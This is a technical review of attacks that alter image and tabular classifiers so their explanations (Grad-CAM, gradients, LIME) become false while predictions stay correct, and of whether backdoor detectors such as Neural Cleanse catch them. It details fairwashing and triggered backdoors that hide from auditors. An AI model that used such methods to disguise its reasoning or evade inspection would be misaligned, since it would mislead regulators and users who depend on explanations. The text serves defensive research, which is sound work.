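# Detecting manipulated model explanations with defences built for prediction attacks

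## False explanations and the question of detecting them

Many machine-learning models give a prediction without a reason, so people who depend on them often also run an explanation method, a procedure that shows which parts of the input mattered most. Whoever controls the model can alter it so that its predictions stay correct while these explanations become false. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) does this to a model that reads chest X-rays for 14 diseases. In the paper's example, the explanation for an ordinary X-ray is a heat map that highlights the region an expert marked as abnormal. If the X-ray has a Moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen, the diagnosis stays the same but the heat map highlights an area unrelated to the disease, so a clinician who trusted the map would look in the wrong place.

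The manipulation hardly affects diagnostic performance. Fang and Choromanska measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it, averaged over the 14 diseases. On ordinary images, the original model and a model manipulated to mislead the explanation method Grad-CAM both reached 0.837. On images with the Moiré pattern added, they reached 0.818 and 0.820, respectively. For these patterned images, 83.7% of the explanation maps moved to the image border, which the attackers had chosen because it is unlikely to contain the object of interest.

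That last percentage is the fooling success rate, the share of maps whose distance from the intended false map falls below a threshold, here 0.2. Fang and Choromanska chose this threshold separately for each network and explanation method, so their rates are hard to compare with anyone else's. Their figure of 99.9% correct maps for ordinary images is also weaker than it sounds, because they counted any map that was not fooled as correct, even if it had shifted somewhere other than the border.

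The attack also works on data other than images. In a second example, Fang and Choromanska manipulated a small network that predicts whether credit card holders will default. For ordinary records, credit balance and payment history rank as the strongest indicators in the explanation. When the fields for education and marital status are "unknown", the customer's sex ranks highest.

### Three ways to explain a prediction

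These explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis on attacks against explanations, describes the methods that most experiments on manipulated models use.

The method of simple gradients measures how strongly the model's output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. If $l(x)_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ on input $x$, the explanation is the absolute gradient of the winning score:

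$$h(x)=\left|\frac{\partial \max_c l(x)_c}{\partial x}\right|$$

The method then keeps the largest value across each pixel's colour channels and usually rescales the result to between 0 and 1. In a deep network the gradient changes abruptly from one point to the next, so the maps look scattered. They show sensitivity, which is not quite the same as relevance.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids, the activation maps, which still preserve the layout of the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score of the class in question depends on it, adds the grids up and stretches the sum to the size of the image. With $a_{k,i}$ for the activation at position $i$ of grid $k$, $|L|$ for the number of positions and $f(x)_c$ for the output for class $c$:

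$$w_{k,c}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f(x)_c}{\partial a_{k,i}},\qquad h(x;c)=\mathrm{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and easy to read, which probably explains their popularity. The paper that introduced the method had 36,871 citations on Google Scholar by February 2026. The maps also depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM highlights the dog to explain "labrador" and the cat to explain "tabby cat".

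LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into segments and produces many variants with some segments greyed out. It queries the model on each variant, for a total of about 2,000 queries by default, and records the probability of the class the model predicted for the full image. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts these probabilities from which segments are missing, and the weights of this linear model are the explanation. SHAP belongs to the same family of methods but scores features by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

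LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by testing the model on altered copies of the input, such as images with parts greyed out. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recounts that, because many of these copies lie outside the range of real data, an attacker can build a model that behaves in a biased way on real data but still produces explanations that look unbiased.

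All of these methods compute their scores from the model itself, so an attacker does not need to alter the explanation software. In the X-ray case, Grad-CAM runs as designed, but the altered network's activations and gradients produce the wrong map.

### Who can alter a model, and what the user checks

An attacker can produce a false explanation without manipulating the model, by tampering with one input at a time. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) added inaudible noise to recordings so that a deepfake detector's heat map changed while its classification stayed the same. Model manipulation, a deliberate change to the weights or the architecture, can affect explanations for many inputs. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) count it among the most common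 threats to explanations, along with backdoors, data poisoning and tampered inputs.

Tampering with each image individually takes much more effort than using a model that has already been manipulated. Noppel reports that crafting tampered versions of ten images against a standard image classifier and Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Once the model has been manipulated, the attacker only has to place the same pattern on each image, or do nothing.

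Training a large network takes data, hardware and time, so many users leave it to somebody else. Companies that train models for clients and people who publish models for download therefore have the opportunity to manipulate them. Noppel adds the intruder who replaces a model already in use. The attacker in his experiments controls the whole training process but must deliver the architecture that the victim expects. If the attack relies on a pattern in the input, the attacker must also insert that pattern, for instance through the software that prepares images for the model or by putting it on a traffic sign.

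Sometimes the attacker is the model's owner. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. To avoid the work of repairing the model, the developer alters it until its explanations no longer show race as important, then submits it to a regulator. Heo, Joo and Moon carried out this manipulation on a standard income dataset. The manipulated model had essentially the same accuracy as the original, but its explanation no longer showed race or sex as important.

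A regulator or client can easily test a model's accuracy using examples with known answers that the model has not seen. In most applications, there are no known correct explanations to test against. Heo and colleagues point out that a regulator would need the original model or the training data to see what the explanation was before manipulation, and owners rarely disclose either.

An attacker must therefore pass the accuracy test, and Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the research on attacks against explanations, write this condition in two forms. Let $F_\theta(x)$ be the class that the original model predicts for input $x$, and $F_{\tilde\theta}(x)$ the class that the manipulated model predicts. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the prediction equals the true label $y$. The manipulated model has similar accuracy if it loses no more than a small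 margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{acc}(F_\theta)-\mathrm{acc}(F_{\tilde\theta})\le\epsilon,\qquad \mathrm{acc}(F)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}[F(x)=y]$$

The other form compares the two models with each other and leaves the true labels out. They agree if they give the same answer, right or wrong, on nearly all inputs:

$$1-\Pr_{x}[F_\theta(x)=F_{\tilde\theta}(x)]\le\epsilon$$

Agreement is a stricter requirement than accuracy when both are measured on the same inputs. Two models that disagree on 2% of inputs can differ in accuracy by at most two points, but two models with 90% accuracy each can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make errors on different ones. Noppel considers accuracy the more realistic condition in most settings. Agreement matters when the attacker replaces a model that people already use, because users might notice new kinds of error.

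Published attacks easily meet the accuracy condition. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Heo and colleagues' manipulations reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. One of the bird classifiers that Fang and Choromanska manipulated was slightly more accurate than its original, at 82.3% against 81.7%. A buyer without the original model cannot measure such a gap, and neither formula contains the explanation $h$.

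### Four kinds of attack

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the attacker wants to happen to the prediction and to the explanation.

| Type of attack | Aim for the prediction | Aim for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | change it | none |
| Explanation-preserving | change it | keep it looking normal |
| Prediction-preserving | keep it correct | change it |
| Dual | change it | change it |

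The last three are explanation-aware attacks. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, call the explanation-preserving attack "full disguise", the prediction-preserving attack "simple fooling" and the dual attack "red herring". Noppel's thesis adds a type in which the attacker changes the explanation and does not care what happens to the prediction.

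The prediction-only attack is the classic backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For example, a classifier might recognise traffic signs perfectly unless a sign has a particular sticker on it. A saliency map can expose this attack because it tends to highlight the sticker, which determined the prediction. In an explanation-preserving attack, the trigger still changes the prediction, but the saliency map looks like the one a model without a backdoor would produce for a sign without the sticker.

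The best variant for an attacker depends on the task. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) gives the example of a program that screens Android apps for malware. An explanation-preserving attack would be useless there, because the program would classify a malicious app as harmless but highlight its malicious features as the reason. A dual attack makes the program classify the app as harmless and highlight harmless features. The attack in the X-ray case is prediction-preserving, so only the explanation goes wrong.

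Prediction-preserving attacks are difficult to detect with a defence that looks for forced predictions, because they cause no wrong predictions. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks at least give such a defence something to find, since they force inputs into the wrong class, as every ordinary backdoor does.

### Triggered and permanent manipulation

The X-ray model's explanations are misleading only when the Moiré pattern is present. The manipulations by Heo and colleagues need no trigger and falsify the explanations of ordinary inputs. In one version, the saliency map highlights the frame of the picture whatever the picture shows. In another, the explanations for two classes are swapped, so in an image with an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "African elephant" highlights the fire engine. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three well-known image networks in this way, and the manipulations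 also worked on validation images not used in the fine-tuning. A model altered to produce false explanations under one explanation method often produced them under others too.

The design of the attacks implies that what an examiner can notice depends on whether the manipulation is triggered or permanent. A triggered manipulation leaves the explanations of ordinary test images looking normal, so an examiner will find nothing, however many they look at, unless one of the images happens to contain the trigger. A permanent manipulation affects the explanation of every test image, but there is no trigger to search for, and a wrong map is only obvious to an examiner who knows what the right one would be. Most people would be suspicious of a map that always highlights the picture frame, but they would be reassured if the explanation of an income model no longer mentioned race.

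Fang and Choromanska also combined the two in a model whose map is false for ordinary images and correct only when the pattern is present. They offer it as a security feature, with the pattern as a key for paying or authorised users, so anyone without the key always gets a manipulated explanation.

### A question left open since 2024

Many defences exist against prediction-only backdoors. Some use validation, testing a model before use to decide whether somebody has manipulated it. Others use sanitisation, altering the model or its inputs to remove a possible manipulation, whether or not anyone has detected one. Noppel and Wressnegger found far fewer defences designed for explanation-aware attacks, which raised the question of whether defences against prediction-only backdoors would also work against these attacks.

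They named three signals that existing detection methods use: unusual patterns in a model's weights, unusual activations of its neurons, and the distance to possible target classes, roughly how small a change is enough to push inputs into one particular class. They wrote that they "strongly assume" similar techniques would work for explanation-aware manipulations as well. They gave no experiment or argument for this, and the assumption is surprising given that Fang and Choromanska had earlier tried several existing defences on their own attack and judged none of them effective. They were a little more careful about sanitisation. They expected fine-pruning, which alternates between removing neurons and retraining on clean data, to remove explanation-aware backdoors too, but said that its effect on prediction-preserving manipulations was unclear.

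They then turned the assumption into the fifth of their open questions for other researchers: to what extent do recent methods of sanitising and validating models work against explanation-preserving, dual "and in particular, prediction-preserving attacks"? They are right to emphasise the last of these because, as they note, the designers of defences against prediction-only attacks did not face manipulations that leave predictions intact.

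Two years later, Noppel repeated the question in nearly the same words in his thesis, which he defended in April 2026. He grouped the three types as "explanation-aware model manipulations" but still singled out prediction-preserving attacks. He still knew of no in-depth work on detecting such manipulations. The strong assumption about detection also reappears, now as the stated reason for asking the question.

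The 2024 expectation about fine-pruning no longer appears in Noppel's thesis. He writes instead that whether such techniques remove explanation-aware manipulations at all "remains an open question", because pruning assumes that a backdoor is located in individual neurons or channels that respond strongly to the trigger, and nobody has established that explanation-aware manipulations produce such neurons. Noppel describes one new sanitisation method designed for these manipulations, in which Kadir and colleagues replace certain normalisation layers after receiving the model, but he leaves open whether it would work against an attacker who expects it.

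The doubt about pruning is hard to reconcile with the earlier confidence about detection. If an explanation-aware manipulation may leave no distinctive neurons to prune, a detector that searches neuron activations for anomalies may also find little.

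## Why correct predictions do not rule out a false explanation

A detector can find a manipulated model only through something the manipulation changed, and the manipulation may leave the model's predictions on real data unchanged. A gradient explanation depends partly on how the model's output changes when the input moves in directions in which real data never vary. An accuracy test uses only real data, so it doesn't constrain the model's behaviour in those directions, and an attacker can use them to shape the explanation.

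### Directions in which real data never move

Suppose two features are equal in every record, $x_2=x_1$, perhaps because a form asks for the same amount twice. The original model is $f(x)=2x_1$ and the altered model is $g(x)=2x_2$. Both give the same score for every record that can occur, such as 6 for (3, 3). Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a gradient-based explanation credits the first feature for $f$ and the second for $g$. To tell the models apart by their scores, an examiner needs an input that never occurs in real data, such as (1, 0), where $f$ gives 2 and $g$ gives 0.

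Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, apply the same idea to a bank that decides on loans. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, the bank can add 1000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for gender, income and tax changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender has the same influence on decisions as before, but its share of the explanation falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

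Images have this kind of redundancy on a much larger scale. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and researchers commonly assume that real images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of digit images built so that this surface is known exactly. A generator produces each 1,024-pixel image from only 10 numbers.

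Anders and colleagues proved how much freedom this leaves. Let the data lie on a surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$ dimensions. For any classifier $g$ with bounded gradients and any target explanation $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i-h^t(x)_i\big)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

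The proof splits the directions at each data point into $d$ that run along the surface and $D-d$ that leave it. The two classifiers have the same values on the surface, so their gradients along it are equal and the attacker cannot change those components. In the other directions, the attacker can always extend the function with any gradient, so those components can match the target exactly. If the explanations are scaled so that no component exceeds 0.5 in size, each of the $d$ components along the surface adds at most 1 to the sum, which gives the bound $d/D$. For the digit images of Bordt and colleagues, the bound is about 0.01.

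The theorem covers simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. It proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training will produce it.

Anders and colleagues also trained manipulated networks on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They trained the networks to make every explanation show the number 42, whatever the image. The false explanations reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. The researchers report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%, which fits the digits and the clothing, but their figures for CIFAR10 show losses of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. The probabilities also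 shifted slightly, so the trained networks only approximate the exact match with the original that the theorem describes.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of an explanation that runs along the data. In the two-feature example the data run in the direction (1, 1), and projecting a gradient $v$ onto that direction gives

$$Pv=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\,(1,1),\qquad P(2,0)=P(0,2)=(1,1)$$

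The difference between the two models disappears. In the loan example, both gradients become roughly (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender dominates again. This works for any manipulated model that matches the original on all data, because the two must have the same gradient along the data.

The projection also removes some true information. The original model in the example uses only $x_1$, but its projected explanation credits both features equally. If $x_1$ were race and $x_2$ a perfect stand-in for it, an examiner could not tell from the projected explanation which of them the model uses.

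The projected maps of the manipulated image networks looked much like those of the original networks. Anders and colleagues then tested the projection against an adaptive attacker, who knew about it and trained the network to falsify the projected maps directly. On FashionMNIST, these maps were considerably harder to falsify than ordinary ones, even when the attacker put more than twice as much weight on the explanation during training. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one training procedure on small images.

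The harder problem is estimating where the data lie. For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours are often pictures of something else, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. The training took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, as a challenging case that requires a lot of computation. The estimate also needs the right number of dimensions. With too many, the projection keeps some of the attacker's directions, and with too few it removes parts of an honest explanation.

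Skipping the projection and flagging any model whose gradients mostly point away from the data would be simpler, but it would raise many false alarms, because the gradients of unmanipulated models also mostly point away from the data. Bordt and colleagues measured the length of the projected gradient as a fraction of the full length. The average was 0.31 for an unmanipulated digit classifier, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Good accuracy does not prevent this. They also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have almost half of its gradients along the data and almost half at right angles to it.

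Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to cause errors, raised the fraction to 0.68. But Heo and colleagues also manipulated an adversarially trained network, and it kept its accuracy and its resistance to perturbed inputs.

### Permanent manipulation of large networks

The theorem describes a perfect manipulation, and Heo and colleagues' ImageNet experiments show how close an attacker can get with large networks. They fine-tuned each network to minimise the usual classification error plus a penalty for explanations that differ from what the attacker wants. They tried highlighting the image's border, swapping the maps of two classes, removing the highlight from the pixels that originally mattered most, and moving the map's centre of mass.

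The table gives the results of the manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM. Each cell shows the fooling success rate in per cent, followed by the accuracy after manipulation.

| Effect on the map | VGG19 (originally 72.4%) | ResNet50 (originally 76.1%) | DenseNet121 (originally 74.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the frame | 89.2; 71.5% | 97.3; 74.2% | 81.8; 73.7% |
| Hides the most important pixels | 96.0; 72.1% | 99.9; 74.7% | 98.3; 73.1% |
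| Moves the centre of mass | 81.0; 70.6% | 67.3; 74.7% | 72.7; 72.4% |
| Swaps elephant / fire engine | 1.0 / 70.0; 71.2% | 76.0 / 87.5; 75.9% | 4.0 / 0.0; 71.7% |

Hiding the true explanation was easier than replacing it with a specific false one. The swap failed almost completely on DenseNet121, and on VGG19 it worked for only one of the two classes. When Heo and colleagues aimed the same swap at LRP instead, it succeeded on VGG19 for at least 94% of the test images in both classes. They chose a separate threshold for each type of manipulation by looking at maps during training, so the rates are comparable within a row but not between rows. Across all their manipulations, including those aimed at LRP, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

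How often a manipulation also fools other explanation methods depends on which method the attacker targeted. When Heo and colleagues manipulated ResNet50 to make LRP highlight the image's frame, they also fooled simple gradients for 81.1% of images and Grad-CAM for 42.1%. When they targeted Grad-CAM, they fooled LRP for only 0.8% of images and simple gradients for 0.0%.

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what a network relies on, in which case its new map would be correct. They used a DenseNet121 fine-tuned so that its Grad-CAM maps hid the important pixels. They perturbed parts of the image in order of importance and measured how much the predictions worsened. When they followed the original model's map, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks worsened almost equally, so both networks relied on much the same regions. When they followed the manipulated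 network's map, the predictions worsened less than with a random order, which indicates that the map was wrong about the network that produced it.

SmoothGrad, which averages simple-gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. On VGG19, producing convincing false maps lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses) by about 10%. This makes sense because the attacker has to change the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each image, not just at the image itself.

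### Scores and internals that change while probabilities stay the same

An examiner who has the original model could look for differences on unnatural inputs such as (1, 0). Some manipulations would pass even that test. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $t(x)$ to every score cancels out:

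$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c+t(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t(x)}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities stay the same for every possible input, but the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of $t$, which the attacker can choose freely. Many explanation methods use raw scores by convention, including simple gradients as defined above.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19 by adding to all class scores a term that depends on the upper left corner of the image. Grad-CAM then highlighted that corner instead of the football or dog it should have located. When they computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities, the maps were the same as before the change. Subtracting the average score of all classes before taking the gradient should also prevent this, because the added term cancels.

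As Lerma and Lucas show, the added term has no effect on the training error, so further training changes the network's other weights exactly as it would in the original and leaves the added connection unchanged. A cleaning method that only fine-tunes on correct labels would therefore not remove that connection.

Grad-CAM is also vulnerable because it uses activations inside the network, and two networks can compute the same scores from different activations. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) added an activation map to a VGG-16 network and cancelled its effect on the scores in the next layer. In theory, this leaves the raw scores unchanged for every input, and the small differences that appeared came from rounding. The modified network's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.594%, against 71.592% for the original, but Grad-CAM showed a blank map or a smiley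 for every image. Testing outputs therefore cannot rule out this kind of manipulation, however many inputs the test covers.

### Labels that stay the same while probabilities change

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients or activations, but attackers can still manipulate their explanations. Accuracy depends only on the predicted class (the hard label), while LIME fits its linear model to that class's probability (a soft label). *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents attacks that exploit this difference.

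In a small invented example, an image has two segments, A and B, and the classifier chooses between two classes, so a class wins when its probability is above 0.5. The table gives the probability of the class that won on the full image.

| Segments left visible | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| neither | 0.55 | 0.55 |

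LIME gives segment A a weight of 0.30 and segment B a weight of 0.05 for the original model, and the reverse for the altered model. Both models predict the same class in all four rows, so comparing their labels reveals no difference, even on LIME's altered copies of the image. Both also give the full image a probability of 0.90, so an examiner with the original model would have to compare probabilities on the altered copies to find the difference.

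Hegde and colleagues used this gap to make a model's explanations uninformative, to hide the features an unfair model relies on, and to move the explanation away from a trigger towards the opposite corner of the image. They tested the attacks on a small collection of photographs and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The attacks still worked when LIME cut up or altered the images differently, and with slight changes they also worked against RISE, another method that queries the model on altered inputs. Adding suitable examples to the training data is enough to carry out the attacks, so an attacker does not need to control training.

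Hegde and colleagues warn that users should not trust such explanations even if they can verify that the answers came from the model. The altered model is a single classifier that handles every query the same way, whereas the one in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) detects probing inputs and treats them differently.

### The traces a manipulation must leave

These gaps limit what a detector can find. The following list is inferred from the definitions and constructions above, not from an experiment. It covers what each manipulation must change, though a particular attack may also leave other traces by accident.

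| Manipulation | Outputs | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, predictions kept | correct classes on real data | no contrast between triggered and ordinary inputs | false on ordinary inputs if the target is a gradient method |
| Triggered, prediction-preserving | correct class with the trigger | some response to the trigger | false only with the trigger |
| Explanation-preserving | trigger forces the wrong class | response strong enough to change the class | normal-looking on the triggered input, but not on the way to it |
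| Dual | trigger forces the wrong class | response strong enough to change the class | false only with the trigger |

Only explanation-preserving and dual attacks necessarily force predictions, so a search for forced predictions may find nothing when a model has been manipulated in another way. The other manipulations may still change outputs without changing the predicted class. Two models with the same raw scores throughout a small neighbourhood of an input have the same gradient there, so falsifying simple gradients must change raw scores somewhere nearby. Falsifying LIME must change probabilities on the altered copies of the input that it uses. Falsifying Grad-CAM need not change any output, as Viering and colleagues showed with their network.

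A trigger that changes the explanation must also change activations inside the network. Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. The gradient in such a network depends only on which units are blocking, so if the trigger changes the gradient, some units must have switched. But ordinary differences between images also switch units, so the response to a trigger may not stand out, and it does not occur on clean test images.

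**Gradients.** An explanation-preserving attack can make the gradient look normal on the triggered image $x_T$, but not everywhere between that image and its clean version $x$. Let $m$ be the target class's score minus the true class's score. Then

$$m(x_T)-m(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(x+s(x_T-x)\big)\cdot(x_T-x)\,ds$$

The trigger in a prediction attack must shift the class scores enough to change the predicted class. If the trigger is a patch, the clean and triggered images differ only in the patch's pixels, so the gradient with respect to those pixels must be substantial somewhere on the straight line between the two images. An examiner who has both images can measure this gradient, but one who has only clean images must first find the trigger.

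Comparing a model's weights with the original file would always reveal a change. Without the original, detection depends on whether the weights look unusual. The attack by Viering and colleagues needed an extra activation map with values far larger than the others, which an examiner could notice by looking at the layers. The triggered attacks by Noppel and colleagues keep the architecture and change only the values of existing weights and biases. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an original and a manipulated ResNet50, and accuracy fell in much the same way for both. Mathematically, a manipulated model's weights need not look different from those of an unmanipulated model trained slightly differently.

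## Searching for triggers by distance to target classes

A prediction-only backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. If a small sticker makes a model read every traffic sign as "speed limit 80", a change no larger than the sticker can push any image into that class. Pushing all images into another class takes a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detection method of the same name based on this difference. Noppel and Wressnegger expected this distance signal to reveal explanation-aware attacks too.

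### How Neural Cleanse works

The user needs the model, including its gradients, and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target of a backdoor and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of every other class there. A patch has two parts. The mask $M$ gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (overwrite it completely), and the pattern $P$ gives the new colours. For pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$, the changed image is

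$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-M_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+M_{i,j}\,P_{i,j,c}$$

For each class $t$, the method then solves

$$\min_{M,P}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}M_{i,j}$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model $f$ assigns the changed image to class $t$. The second term penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the final patch sends more than 99% of the images to class $t$. The sum of the mask values is the patch's size, $s_t$.

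The next step is to check whether one class has an unusually small patch. The anomaly index measures how far a size is from the median of all sizes, relative to how much the sizes usually vary:

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation, which one extreme value hardly affects. If the sizes are normally distributed, multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median size.

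Suppose the patches for ten classes have sizes 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 108. The median is 99 and the median absolute deviation is 4.5, so the denominator is about 6.67. The first class has an index of 79/6.67, or about 11.8, and no other index exceeds 1.4. If the first size were 96 instead of 20, the median would still be 99, but the largest index would be about 1.7 and Neural Cleanse would not flag the model.

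Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and the corresponding clean models were all below 2. In two of the backdoored face models, the method also flagged classes without a backdoor, 23 in one and 1 in the other. The patch it finds is the smallest one that works, which may differ from the attacker's trigger. In one face model, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the recovered patch had a size of 311.

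The comparison fails if the trigger is large or if many classes have one. In 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, square triggers larger than 14 × 14 no longer stood out. Detection also became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, because small patches were then no longer unusual.

### The test on falsified explanations

Fang and Choromanska trained their models to give triggered images their correct labels, so the trigger does not bring an image closer to any particular class. The patch sizes should therefore look like the second list above, with 96 in place of 20. The same reasoning applies to permanent manipulations that keep predictions correct. Retraining a model could still change the distances between classes by accident, so an experiment is useful.

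Besides the chest X-rays, Fang and Choromanska used photographs of 200 bird species. They manipulated two networks for the birds, VGG19 and ResNet50, and one for the X-rays, DenseNet121. The trigger for the birds was "Nashville", a popular photo filter that changes the colours of the whole picture. For the X-rays it was the Moiré pattern.

The attacks targeted simple gradients, Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp. VisualBackProp averages the activation maps in each layer and combines these averages from the last convolutional layer back to the input, without using gradients. Fang and Choromanska trained 18 models, two for each combination of network and explanation method. One was trained to move the map to the image border and the other to remove the highlight from the most important pixels.

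Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp were easier to fool than simple gradients. Success rates were 84% to 99.8% for Grad-CAM, 77% to 99.9% for VisualBackProp and 44% to 79% for simple gradients. Fang and Choromanska chose the thresholds used to calculate these rates by looking at how the maps changed during training.

Some of the manipulated models also lost more accuracy than an attacker would like. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 80.6% to 73.3% for the VGG19 trained to move simple-gradient maps to the border. A buyer who knew this network's usual accuracy on the bird photographs might become suspicious.

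Fang and Choromanska also trained models to fool all three explanation methods at once and tested Neural Cleanse on them. The table shows these models' fooling success rates (%) and their performance, with the original model's performance in brackets. Performance is top-1 accuracy for the birds and AUROC for the X-rays.

| Model and effect on the map | Grad-CAM | Simple gradients | VisualBackProp | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
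|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, moved to border | 97.7 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 75.0% (80.6%) | 66.2% (76.1%) |
| VGG19, important pixels hidden | 95.4 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 76.8% (80.6%) | 70.5% (76.1%) |
| ResNet50, moved to border | 99.8 | 95.7 | 99.0 | 80.1% (81.7%) | 75.5% (78.6%) |
| ResNet50, important pixels hidden | 98.6 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 81.1% (81.7%) | 77.6% (78.6%) |
| DenseNet121, moved to border | 96.8 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 0.835 (0.837) | 0.820 (0.818) |
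| DenseNet121, important pixels hidden | 96.7 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 0.836 (0.837) | 0.822 (0.818) |

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models that Fang and Choromanska tested. They also judged activation clustering, fine-pruning and image denoising ineffective.

Neural Cleanse searches for a change that sends nearly all images to one class. On triggered images, the VGG19 in the first row was about ten percentage points less accurate than the original, and the additional errors would be far too few to do this even if they all landed in the same class. Fang and Choromanska instead explain the Neural Cleanse result by saying that their attacks cause no significant drop in accuracy, which is not quite the right reason because Neural Cleanse does not measure accuracy.

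The result agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than it seems, because Neural Cleanse might have missed the photo filter even if the filter had forced a class. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) compare detection methods on backdoors that send all triggered images to one class. Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of the models with a patch trigger, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 51% of those with a filter trigger. They took most of these figures from an earlier study. A useful control, which Fang and Choromanska do not report, would be a bird classifier in which the Nashville filter does force a class. If Neural Cleanse missed that model too, its failure on the falsified explanations would be weak evidence about explanations.

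### Searching for a change that moves the saliency map

One could adapt the search to look for false explanations directly. Let $h(x)$ be the saliency map for image $x$, $r$ a possible false map, $d$ a measure of how much two maps differ, and $F(x)$ the predicted class. The search would then be

$$\min_{M,P}\ \sum_{x\in X}d\big(h(x'),r\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}M_{i,j}\qquad\text{subject to } F(x')=F(x)$$

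There seems to be no published test of this idea, so the following is reasoning, not a result.

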